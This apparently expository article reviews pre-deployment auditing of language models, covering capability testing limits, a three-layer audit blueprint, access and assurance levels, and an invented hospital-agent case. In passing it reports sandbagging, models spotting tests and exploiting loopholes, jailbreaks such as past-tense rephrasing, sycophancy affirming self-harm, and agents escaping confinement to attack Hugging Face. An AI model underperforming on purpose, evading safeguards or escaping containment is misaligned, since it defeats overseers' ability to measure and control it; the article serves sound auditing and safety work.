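# Pre-deployment auditing of language models and the limits of capability evaluation

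## What an audit of a language model is

In an audit of a language model, independent auditors systematically gather and judge evidence about the model, or about an organisation that builds or uses it, and report the result. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue, answer or act on the text a user gives it. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on such models. Auditors examine many matters, including the privacy of people whose words are in the training data and the fair treatment of job applicants. In the hardest audits, they try to find out before a model's release whether it could help someone cause severe harm, such as by breaking into a power company's computers or making a biological weapon.

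### From training to product

Much of the difficulty comes from the way companies make and sell these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes six stages. First the company collects and cleans its data. Then, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training the company refines the base model, for instance by having it imitate good answers or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

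In the fourth stage, integration, engineers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search, filters that block harmful content, or the "scaffolding" that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. In this vocabulary, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts. The next stage is release. A company can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive replies. The last stage, monitoring and updates, continues for as long as the model is in use.

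A language model often passes from one company to another. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product on the model or uses such a product. Usage varies, and the Safety Report's glossary also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a bank can run a customer-service assistant on a model that it did not train and can access only through the API.

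The evidence an auditor needs is split between the developer and the deployer, so an audit that examines only one of them misses important information. The developer knows what went into the training data, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Much of this stays unpublished, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets. The deployer knows what the product is for, who uses it, which files and accounts it can access and what happens when it fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them, and developers struggle to keep track of the full range of uses.

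### Three older practices

Auditors of language models borrow from three existing practices. IT auditors examine how a company develops software, including who approves changes, what records exist, and whether quality controls work as documented. Computer scientists test and verify models, for example by giving them chosen inputs and checking the outputs against a specification. Product certifiers test goods for safety and legal compliance before they go on sale.

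Certification has the best-known history. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace the German inspection bodies known as TÜV back to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI to follow that example before its first disaster. The comparison only partly holds, because a boiler has one job and fails in roughly known ways, while a language model has many possible uses, including some that no inspector thought of and its next deployer may find. Certification is therefore only part of auditing, which one blueprint divides into three layers: the developer's organisation, the model, and the products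 that run on it.

### Kinds of audit

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks an organisation or system against an existing rule. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools in hiring decisions to obtain an independent audit. A risk audit starts from an open question, such as what a new model could do for a computer criminal. The auditors have no checklist, and their most useful finding may be something that nobody asked about.

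Compliance alone gives little assurance about a language model, because the rules are new and developers wrote many of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but this doesn't show whether the framework is strict enough. There is also no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

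Audits also differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, a unit inside the company does the work, and it should report to the board and be independent of the team it examines. In an external audit, an outside party does the work. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes Risk Reports about its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has taken part in several reviews of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but their employer has a product to sell, and management may ignore advice that would cost it money. External auditors have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but they usually have far less access.

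Auditing a model before release can prevent harm, but auditors have to anticipate how people will use it. After release, they can study real use, but some of the harm may already have occurred. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes a case from April 2025 in which OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how strongly its model GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

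Later changes to a model can also make an earlier audit out of date. The Safety Report describes a study of models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. They became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. The audit before release matters even more when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

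### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers make it try. They might ask it to find a flaw in software or correct a laboratory procedure. Propensity is what a model tends to do. GPT-4o's problem was its propensity to agree with users. People already knew it could do this, but they were surprised by how often it did and about what.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, gives a practical reason to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. According to the paper, a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when the system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its surroundings will allow the damage to follow. How much each property matters depends on the danger being considered. The model's capabilities mostly matter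 when the concern is criminal misuse, because the criminal supplies the intention, but its tendencies matter just as much when the concern is that the model itself will act against its users.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from an ability the model has. They include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. A model that refuses a request for attack code may still be able to write it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite a large competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. The Safety Report mentions that just putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get past safeguards.

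The results of testing a finished model depend on both its ability and the safeguards that restrict it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing before and after the developer applies safeguards, and publishing both results. The first result reflects the model's ability without them, and the difference between the two shows how much the safeguards helped against the attacks the testers tried. Some testers also separate ability from safeguards by using a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without refusal training.

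### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Tests can establish what a model can do at least (a lower bound) far more easily than what it can do at most (an upper bound).

Suppose an auditor writes a short program with a deliberate security flaw and asks a model to find the flaw. If the model points to the right line and explains how an intruder would exploit it, the auditor has evidence that the model can find a flaw of this kind with this prompt and these tools, even if it fails on later attempts. The auditor does have to rule out other explanations, because a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut or repeat an answer from its training data. Both are unlikely when the flaw is new and the model explains it correctly. The success is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, because it doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether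 it could do something harder.

Now suppose the model replies that the program looks fine. At least four explanations fit:

- The ability is missing.
- The test was weak. Perhaps the prompt was unclear, the model had no means of running the program, or the scoring software rejected a correct answer.
- The model was unlucky. Its outputs vary from one attempt to the next, and a second attempt might have succeeded.
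- The model held back, either because its safeguards stopped it or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

A single wrong answer does not show why the model failed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to improve training, treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and requires consistent failure across similar items before identifying a weakness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on an older distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (displaying it successfully). For example, a person who knows a poem by heart has the competence to recite it but may still stumble on stage.

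A developer's evaluation result depends on the prompts its staff wrote, the software they put around the model and the money they spent on extra training. An outsider with better software or more computing power may get further, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report what models can do, argues further that a claim about a model is really about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the model's performance.

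Sometimes a model fails a test because it cannot do the task. Gaps in testing create uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses, but they do not prove that a dangerous ability exists. However, a developer who wants to release a model without stronger safeguards, on the ground that it cannot do some harmful thing, needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and failing a test does not provide one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends reading results as lower bounds and leaving a conservative safety margin above them. That is sensible, but choosing the size of the margin requires some idea of how much the test missed.

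### The state of testing in 2026

Two general assessments from 2026 find current tests inadequate. In the Safety Report, published in February, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They write that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that reliable testing became harder over the preceding year because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

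The Singapore Consensus, published in July after a meeting of researchers, companies and officials from 13 countries, says more bluntly that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It explains that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the risk. It also calls AI evaluation an immature field. The two documents are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second, and they share some writers. But contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would gain from a more favourable judgement.

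Governments and laboratories have begun to rely on outside evaluators. At the end of September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic has since started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already requires independent assessment in some circumstances, as Koivula and Tlaie note. But no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. Both AI companies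 and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

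## Three layers of audit and who answers for what

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sets out a blueprint with three layers: a governance audit of the developer's organisation, a model audit of the model itself, and an application audit of a product built on the model. The blueprint covers what to audit, when, and by which criteria. The paper uses "technology provider" for the developer and "downstream developer" for a company that builds a product on the model, which is one kind of deployer. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme, with a few changes, to systems that produce images, sound and code.

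| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The developer's procedures, incentives and management systems | The trained model | A product that runs on the model |
| When | Before companies build products on the model | After initial training and before release | Before the product's release and continuously afterwards |
| Tasks | Review management structures; create an audit trail; map roles and responsibilities | Test chosen characteristics, such as performance and robustness; review the training data | Check the product's purpose; assess its effects on people and the environment |
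| Access | Highest: documents, staff, facilities, training data | Middle: the model, its parameters, its training data and objectives | Low: ordinary use of the product, public documents, sometimes input data |
| Output | A full report on weaknesses, usually confidential | A report on the model's properties and limitations | Logs of the product's outputs; findings, public at least in summary |
| Readers | The developer's managers and directors; for selected parts, regulators and deployers | The developer's own teams; deployers | The public, regulators and the developer |

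### Why one layer is not enough

Earlier AI auditors mostly examined systems with one job in a known setting, such as analysing radiology images or detecting corporate fraud. They could ask what the system was for and observe its effects on people. Neither approach works well for a language model before release, because it has no single purpose and nobody has used it yet. Even the developer knows little about what its customers will build. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine the model on its own and tell the companies that build on it where its limits lie. They see this middle layer as their main addition, since engineers already had established ways to audit organisations and finished products. They also warn that the older technical methods need significant changes to suit a model with so many possible uses.

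Testing the model can't replace the other two layers. Some faults start before there is a model to test, for instance in how a company collected its training data, and others only become visible in a particular use. A model auditor may find that the training data reflect historic injustices, but what counts as unlawful discrimination varies between countries and uses, so the auditor can't tell from the model alone whether a hiring tool will break the law.

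These arguments account for three of the seven claims on which the blueprint rests. Another is that checking compliance with existing rules gives too little assurance, for the reasons given earlier. The remaining three concern how auditors should work:

- The auditors should come from outside the company, because strong competition between developers makes the weaknesses of internal audits worse.
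- Developers should collaborate with the auditors, because they have the expertise and resources that the tests require. The alternative is an adversarial audit, in which outsiders probe a system without privileged access in order to expose harm.
- Some auditing should continue after release, because new abilities and new effects can appear that nobody found beforehand.

Outside auditors who collaborate closely with a developer may end up judging work they helped shape. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues accept that one can reasonably doubt such an audit's independence, but they still prefer collaboration because an auditor without the developer's help sees too little. They argue for continuous auditing partly because some models keep learning from new data, though they note that a model stops doing so once the developer has fixed its weights. The better reason today is that developers replace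 their models and deployers give those models new tools.

### The developer's organisation

A governance audit has three tasks, which Mökander, Schuett and colleagues describe as "merely a minimum baseline".

Auditors review the company's management structures to check whether staff follow good practice and whether the quality controls would catch risks specific to language models. A developer employs its own quality experts, but confirmation bias can stop them from recognising a critical flaw in their company's work. Auditors should distinguish accountability from blame at this stage, since the review works best when staff help to find the risks.

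They also create an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Much of it can consist of documents the industry already uses, such as model cards, which summarise a model's intended uses and test results, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from. A deployer's auditors can use the trail to compare a product with the model's stated purpose, and the developer can write the intended uses into its licences. Keeping the trail also makes the developer's staff justify their choices in writing. The record of the testers' prompts and tools is the most important part of the trail for judging a claim that a model cannot do something.

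The remaining task is to map who is responsible for what, so that someone answers for a failure. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues cite a 2018 study of image recognition, in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial systems for classifying gender from faces were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems once the findings were public, which suggests that the cause was poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show that a map of roles would have prevented the error. Such a map might have made clear whose job it was to look for it.

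The company's managers and directors receive the full report of a governance audit. The report may include recommendations, but the company decides whether to follow them. Regulators and deployers receive selected parts at most, so a deployer that relies on the audit is relying partly on someone else's choice of what to pass on.

### The model

Auditors who don't know a model's final use can examine fixed properties, such as the completeness of the training data, or test the model on many possible uses and combine the scores. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues think testing many uses may be a more productive way to measure performance. Inspecting the data is often expensive and technically hard.

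They suggest three criteria for choosing which characteristics to test. A characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning that auditors can link it to a particular risk. It should be predictably transferable, so that a finding about the model also says something about products that run on it. And it should be "meaningfully operationalisable", which means that auditors can assess it with available tools. They give four examples:

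- Performance is how well the model does on various tasks. A benchmark called GLUE combines results from several language tasks into one score and compares it with a human baseline. Models soon reached the level of non-expert humans on tests of this kind, so auditors should use many tests, including harder ones.
- Robustness is how well the model copes with unexpected prompts and unusual cases. AdvGLUE, for example, measures how easily misleading inputs fool a model. Robustness can also mean equal performance for different groups of people, and one test will not cover both meanings.
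- Information security is how difficult it is to extract training data from the model. Attackers can recover personal details such as names and social security numbers. A metric called exposure estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences, but auditors need the training data to calculate it.
- Truthfulness is how well the model separates fact from plausible falsehood. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions from 38 domains, including healthcare and politics, and gives a percentage score. A good score doesn't imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised domain.

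In 2024, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar left truthfulness off the list and stressed that the other three characteristics were only examples. The benchmarks are old for this field, but an auditor can still apply the three criteria to a newer test.

The developer can use the findings of a model audit to retrain the model or tighten its licence terms, and deployers can use them to design products that stay within the model's limits. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues expect a model audit to make claims about the model more precise, not to prove that the model is ethical in general.

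### The product

In an application audit, auditors check whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model, and they assess how the product's outputs affect people and the environment. They can begin in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the real one, and they continue once people use the product, because real settings differ from test settings in unforeseen ways. They usually need expertise in the product's field, so a medical product may need different auditors from those who tested the model. Existing institutions could do some of this work. For example, medical devices already go through testing and certification, which could include an audit of the language model inside a new device.

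### How much auditors get to see

The blueprint takes its levels of access from Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*. They found the usual contrast between a "black box", which auditors can only use from outside, and a "white box", which they can inspect completely, too crude. They distinguish seven levels:

1. Process access: auditors cannot use the system at all and work through checklists about its development.
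2. Model access, or black box: they can send inputs of their own and read the outputs.
3. Input data access: they can also run the system on the inputs that the developer used to train and validate it.
4. Outcome access: they can also compare the outputs with what actually happened.
5. Parameter manipulation: they can also change the model's parameters, but they don't know the type of model or its training objective.
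6. Learning goal: they also know the objective and the training procedure, so they can retrain the model.
7. White box: they know everything that the developer knows about the system.

At each higher level of access, auditors can give more detailed feedback and the company keeps less secret. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues ask for white-box access in a governance audit. For a model audit they ask for what they call medium-level access, but this corresponds to level 6 because they want auditors to review the training objectives and change the parameters. For an application audit they consider level 2 sufficient, or in some cases level 3.

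The seven levels fit governance audits awkwardly, because they rank access to an algorithm and a governance audit examines a company. Level 1 is also about how a company works. *Towards algorithm auditing*, a later and fuller account of the levels, places the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms at level 1, since those auditors assess the platforms' processes for reducing risk. So a company could truthfully say that outsiders had audited its governance when they had only filled in a checklist. In the blueprint, a governance audit involves interviews with staff and privileged access to documents and facilities.

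Koshiyama and colleagues also think white-box access suits internal auditors or in-house consultants better, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this burden but reply that auditors of IT systems routinely receive full access to internal reports and records. Anthropic decided to give a METR team employee-like access, which suggests that at least one large developer finds this workable with outsiders.

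Low access for application audits is harder to defend. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim and colleagues, 2021) recommends that access depend on risk, with high-level access for high-risk systems such as those employers use in recruitment. *Towards algorithm auditing* likewise reserves the white-box level for medium to high risks. Risk is the better guide for products that act on their own, because an auditor who sees only what such a product reports to its user may miss the files it opened and the commands it ran.

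### An invented example

Suppose Developer A licenses a language model through an API, and Deployer B uses it to build an agent that administers hospital computer networks. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of actions; this one installs updates, resets accounts and looks for faults. Developer A claims that its model cannot complete a multi-step network attack without expert help. In such an attack, an intruder might break into one computer, gain wider permissions, and move from there to the machines that hold patient records.

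The table assigns each of six questions about the model and the agent to a layer and a responsible party. That party must give the auditors evidence and act on what they find.

| Question | Layer | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| Who at Developer A can stop a release because of a bad test result? | Governance | Developer A |
| Which version of the model did Developer A test for network attacks, with which tools, and what did it change afterwards? | Governance | Developer A |
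| Can the model complete a multi-step network attack without expert help? | Model | Developer A |
| How easily do hostile instructions, hidden in a file that the model reads, mislead it? | Model | Developer A |
| Does the agent's purpose fall within the uses that Developer A permits? | Application | Deployer B, using the terms that Developer A wrote |
| What happens in a hospital when the agent makes a mistake, and who notices? | Application | Deployer B |

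The layers overlap. Deployer B decides which files its agent reads, so it shares the problem of hostile instructions. It can also make Developer A's main claim out of date by giving the model new tools or access. A model that fails to attack a network when it can only write text might succeed with a network scanner, an administrator's password and permission to keep trying. Developer A has to answer for the model it tested, but only Deployer B knows what it has added. Deployer B's auditors should at least check whether Developer A's tests included comparable tools. If they did not, somebody has to test the model with those additions.

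### What passes between the layers

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues argue that the three audits provide effective assurance only together, because auditors at each layer need findings from the others. The example shows what goes wrong when auditors don't get those findings.

A governance audit requires the developer to define its model's intended and prohibited uses. If Developer A never wrote these down, Deployer B's auditors can check whether the hospital agent is lawful, but they would have to guess from advertising and user instructions whether the model was meant for that use.

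Deployer B needs a report on the model's limits from the model audit. Suppose the report contains the sentence "the model cannot carry out a network attack" but omits that the testers gave the model no tools. Deployer B might then decide it doesn't need to restrict the agent's permissions. Each company would have relied on an audit without examining the agent as hospitals will use it.

Information also has to travel back to the developer. Auditors at the application layer produce logs of what the product did, which the developer should use to redesign the model and revise its model card. Suppose the agent, while repairing a fault, gets around an access control by a method it never showed in Developer A's tests. If Deployer B blocks that method but tells nobody, Developer A will go on making the same claim to all its other customers. The same will happen if Deployer B sends the log and nobody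 at Developer A reads it, so governance auditors must also check that the developer has a working procedure for feedback from products.

This reasoning is persuasive, but Mökander, Schuett and colleagues derive it from how the layers depend on each other and report no trial of all three together. The closest thing to a field test is in Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), which includes the blueprint as a chapter. For 12 months he observed the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an AI audit with an external auditor. His observations are useful evidence of what an audit requires of a company, but they don't show whether a warning would get from one company's auditors to another company's engineers.

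### Compulsory and selective audits

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues would make governance and model audits mandatory for every company that designs and distributes language models. They would use application audits more selectively, but they don't give a rule for choosing which products to audit. The obvious choice is to rank products by possible harm, which would put the hospital agent well above a program that drafts birthday greetings.

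Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar suggest that developers could enforce application audits themselves, by giving products access to their models only if those products are audited. They concede that a developer might lose some products this way. Deployers could switch to a competitor that doesn't impose this condition, so the arrangement probably needs to be backed by a law or an agreement among developers.

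Requiring governance audits also assumes that only a few organisations can train and distribute such models. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar accept that the scheme would need rethinking if training became much cheaper or most developers published their models openly.

### Where the blueprint falls short

The blueprint leaves open who should carry out the audits, because institutions differ between countries and industries and because any external auditor could use its procedure. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues describe five possibilities: private firms paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations, and an international organisation. They say the procedure's effectiveness does not depend on this choice, yet in the same passage they write that "any auditing procedure will only be as good as the institution delivering it". The two statements can't both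 be right, and the second is more plausible, since a firm that depends on Developer A for its income has a reason to go easy on it. The 2024 version repeats the warning about institutions but omits the claim that effectiveness is independent of them. Mökander adds in his thesis that, without a shared understanding of what such audits are, claims to have passed one are hard to verify and may create a false sense of security.

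Deployers don't have to undergo governance audits under this scheme. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues considered requiring them but decided it would be too difficult, because so many separate companies build on the same models. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar reached the same conclusion a year later. That difficulty is a good reason not to inspect every small company with a chatbot, but a poor reason to exempt Deployer B, whose agent can change accounts across a hospital. An auditor who examines only the product may never ask who at Deployer B decides which passwords the agent receives, or who can switch it off at night. One option would be to make governance audits selective too, and require them of the deployers whose products could do the most damage.

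Model audits depend on measurements, and a measurement may not capture what its name suggests, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. TruthfulQA produces a percentage, but people disagree about what truthfulness is, and a developer can train for the test. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar ask what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would mean. The original blueprint answers that courts decide every day what counts as true without first settling the philosophy, and that some measures are better than others even if none is perfect. That justifies using imperfect tests, as long as the auditors report exactly what they tested. If Developer A's model does badly in a written exam on network security, the auditors should report the exam result rather than claim that the model cannot attack a network.

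The four model characteristics leave out hazardous capabilities, which is the most important gap for Developer A's claim. In the blueprint, "information security" covers only data that leak out of the model, not network attacks. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues do consider malicious use, including scams and large-scale fraud, but to reduce it they rely mainly on governance audits, in which auditors check licences and access rules. Checking these safeguards doesn't show what the model can do.

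In their defence, they present the four characteristics as examples and invite auditors to amend the list. They also want the results of model audits to help restrict the spread of dangerous capabilities, which requires someone to test for those capabilities. An auditor can therefore add a test for network attacks to the model audit and still follow the scheme.

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues set three criteria for the abilities an audit should cover: relevance, predictable transfer and measurability. The ability to attack a network is clearly relevant to severe harm, but it doesn't transfer predictably, since the model may fail in Developer A's test and succeed with Deployer B's tools. It is also hard to measure, and the researchers admit that requiring measurability "sets a high bar". An auditor who followed the criteria strictly could drop the ability because it is unpredictable and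 hard to measure, which is also why it is worrying. For severe risks it would be safer to keep the ability on the list and report how uncertain the result is.

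## Choosing the auditor, the access and the level of assurance

Before anyone tests whether Developer A's model can carry out network attacks, someone has to decide who the auditors will be, what they may see, how long they have, and which parts of the company they may examine. These decisions limit what the auditors can conclude, however well they test. For example, two teams may both report finding no dangerous ability, when one had three weeks and API access and the other spent six months inside the company.

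*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such reports apart. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best available. An AAL states how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, much as auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The seven access levels of Koshiyama and colleagues rank how much of an algorithm auditors can see, whereas an AAL also depends on the audit's length, its methods, and how much the auditors have to trust what the company tells them.

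### The four levels

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | API access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; the reasoning it writes out before answering | Partial access to the internals of key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs | Full access to all models, training data and detailed records of computing use | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure; inspection of weights and training data |
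| Access to the organisation | Written statements, an organisation chart, a few key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Several independent teams with full access; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Physical checks of hardware; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
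| What it cannot exclude | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems in parts nobody sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring, or tampered hardware | Wholly new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |
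| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and negligence, but they assume that the company isn't deceiving them. From AAL-3, they also look for deception. Brundage and colleagues write that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is designed for such sceptics and borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. They suggest that it could one day be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

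In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access close to AAL-1, the bottom of the scale. METR had API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the two higher levels depend on large investments starting soon. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess models for developers and would have more work if companies took the advice. The list of what each level misses is still useful, because readers can use it to judge when to distrust an audit.

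Developers fear that auditors with deep access will leak trade secrets or lose control of the weights. The paper points to company mergers, where a small team reads confidential files in a sealed-off "clean room". Auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises with monitored computers. The arrangement also has to prevent the developer from watching the auditors' tests, since a developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

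Files are also useless to an auditor without the time and people to make sense of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

### A level for Developer A

An AAL-1 audit would be the cheapest way to check Developer A's claim. After three weeks, the auditors might report no evidence that the model can complete a multi-step network attack. That report could be accurate without settling whether the claim is true, because an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that only appear with skilled elicitation.

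AAL-2 suits this claim better. The auditors would have months to build tools for the model, and they could remove every safeguard so they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. They could look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and they would check that the model they tested is the one Developer A sells. Deployer B needs to know this before it gives its agent the passwords to a hospital network.

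The auditors should not spend all that time repeating Developer A's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check how the developer did its work, from robustness assessments, in which they apply their own methods. A confirmatory assessment can show that Developer A reported its results honestly and didn't select only the flattering ones. But if Developer A's tests were too lenient on the model, an exact repetition will be too.

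AAL-3 would give more confidence, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged it very difficult at best. Much of what it adds is protection against concealment, but Developer A's claim can be false even if everyone at the company is honest. If Developer A had misled auditors before, AAL-2 would rest on an assumption that the auditors had reason to reject, and they should say that no audit available today can support the claim.

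### When a correct finding misleads

Auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because people treat one part as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it happens, two of which depend on what the auditors choose to examine.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Developers usually keep several versions of each model from different stages of training, along with previews for business partners, versions adapted for single customers, unreleased research models, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose auditors find that the model Developer A sells through its API cannot complete an attack, while Developer A's engineers use a newer, more capable model to maintain the company's own servers.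 The finding is true of the model on sale, but it would be wrong to apply it to Developer A as a whole.

Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for a list of every model and system, including those in development, and by stating in the report which ones they examined. They can also compare the list with records of the company's computing use. A large amount of unexplained computing may mean that the list is missing a system, or that the company has lost track of its own work. But reliable records of this kind are technically hard to produce, and at the lower assurance levels auditors will probably have to take the company's word for them.

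Boundary mismatch is a security problem because a company may protect its public API well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the stored weights or the training computers poorly guarded. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the API's protections. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen, and they think there are probably more cases that nobody knows about.

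How much the security of the model's weights matters depends on the developer's argument for safety. If the developer argues that its filters block requests for network attacks, the argument fails once the weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the filters. If it argues that the model is unable to carry out an attack, the argument holds after a theft only if the model would still be unable to do so after the thief had spent months training it further. Auditors who have read only about the API's security can't judge either argument.

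### Harm before release

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, the agents regained access to the internet without authorisation and carried out over 17,000 actions in a weekend. OpenAI's staff decided how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when models coordinated to escape their confinement, and how soon to resume afterwards.

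None of those decisions concerned a product on sale, so an application audit would have had nothing to examine. A model audit in the weeks before release could have come too late. A governance audit might have helped if its auditors had asked who supervised tests of unreleased models and who had the authority to stop one. The incident therefore strongly supports Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally.

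Outside testers can cause the same kind of trouble. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. Developer A's auditors would be working with a model whose safeguards had been lowered for testing, which makes it more dangerous than the public version. They would give it attack tools and tell it to break into a network. Before they start, they need a network with no route to the outside, someone to watch the test and end it if necessary, and an agreement about whom to warn if something gets out.

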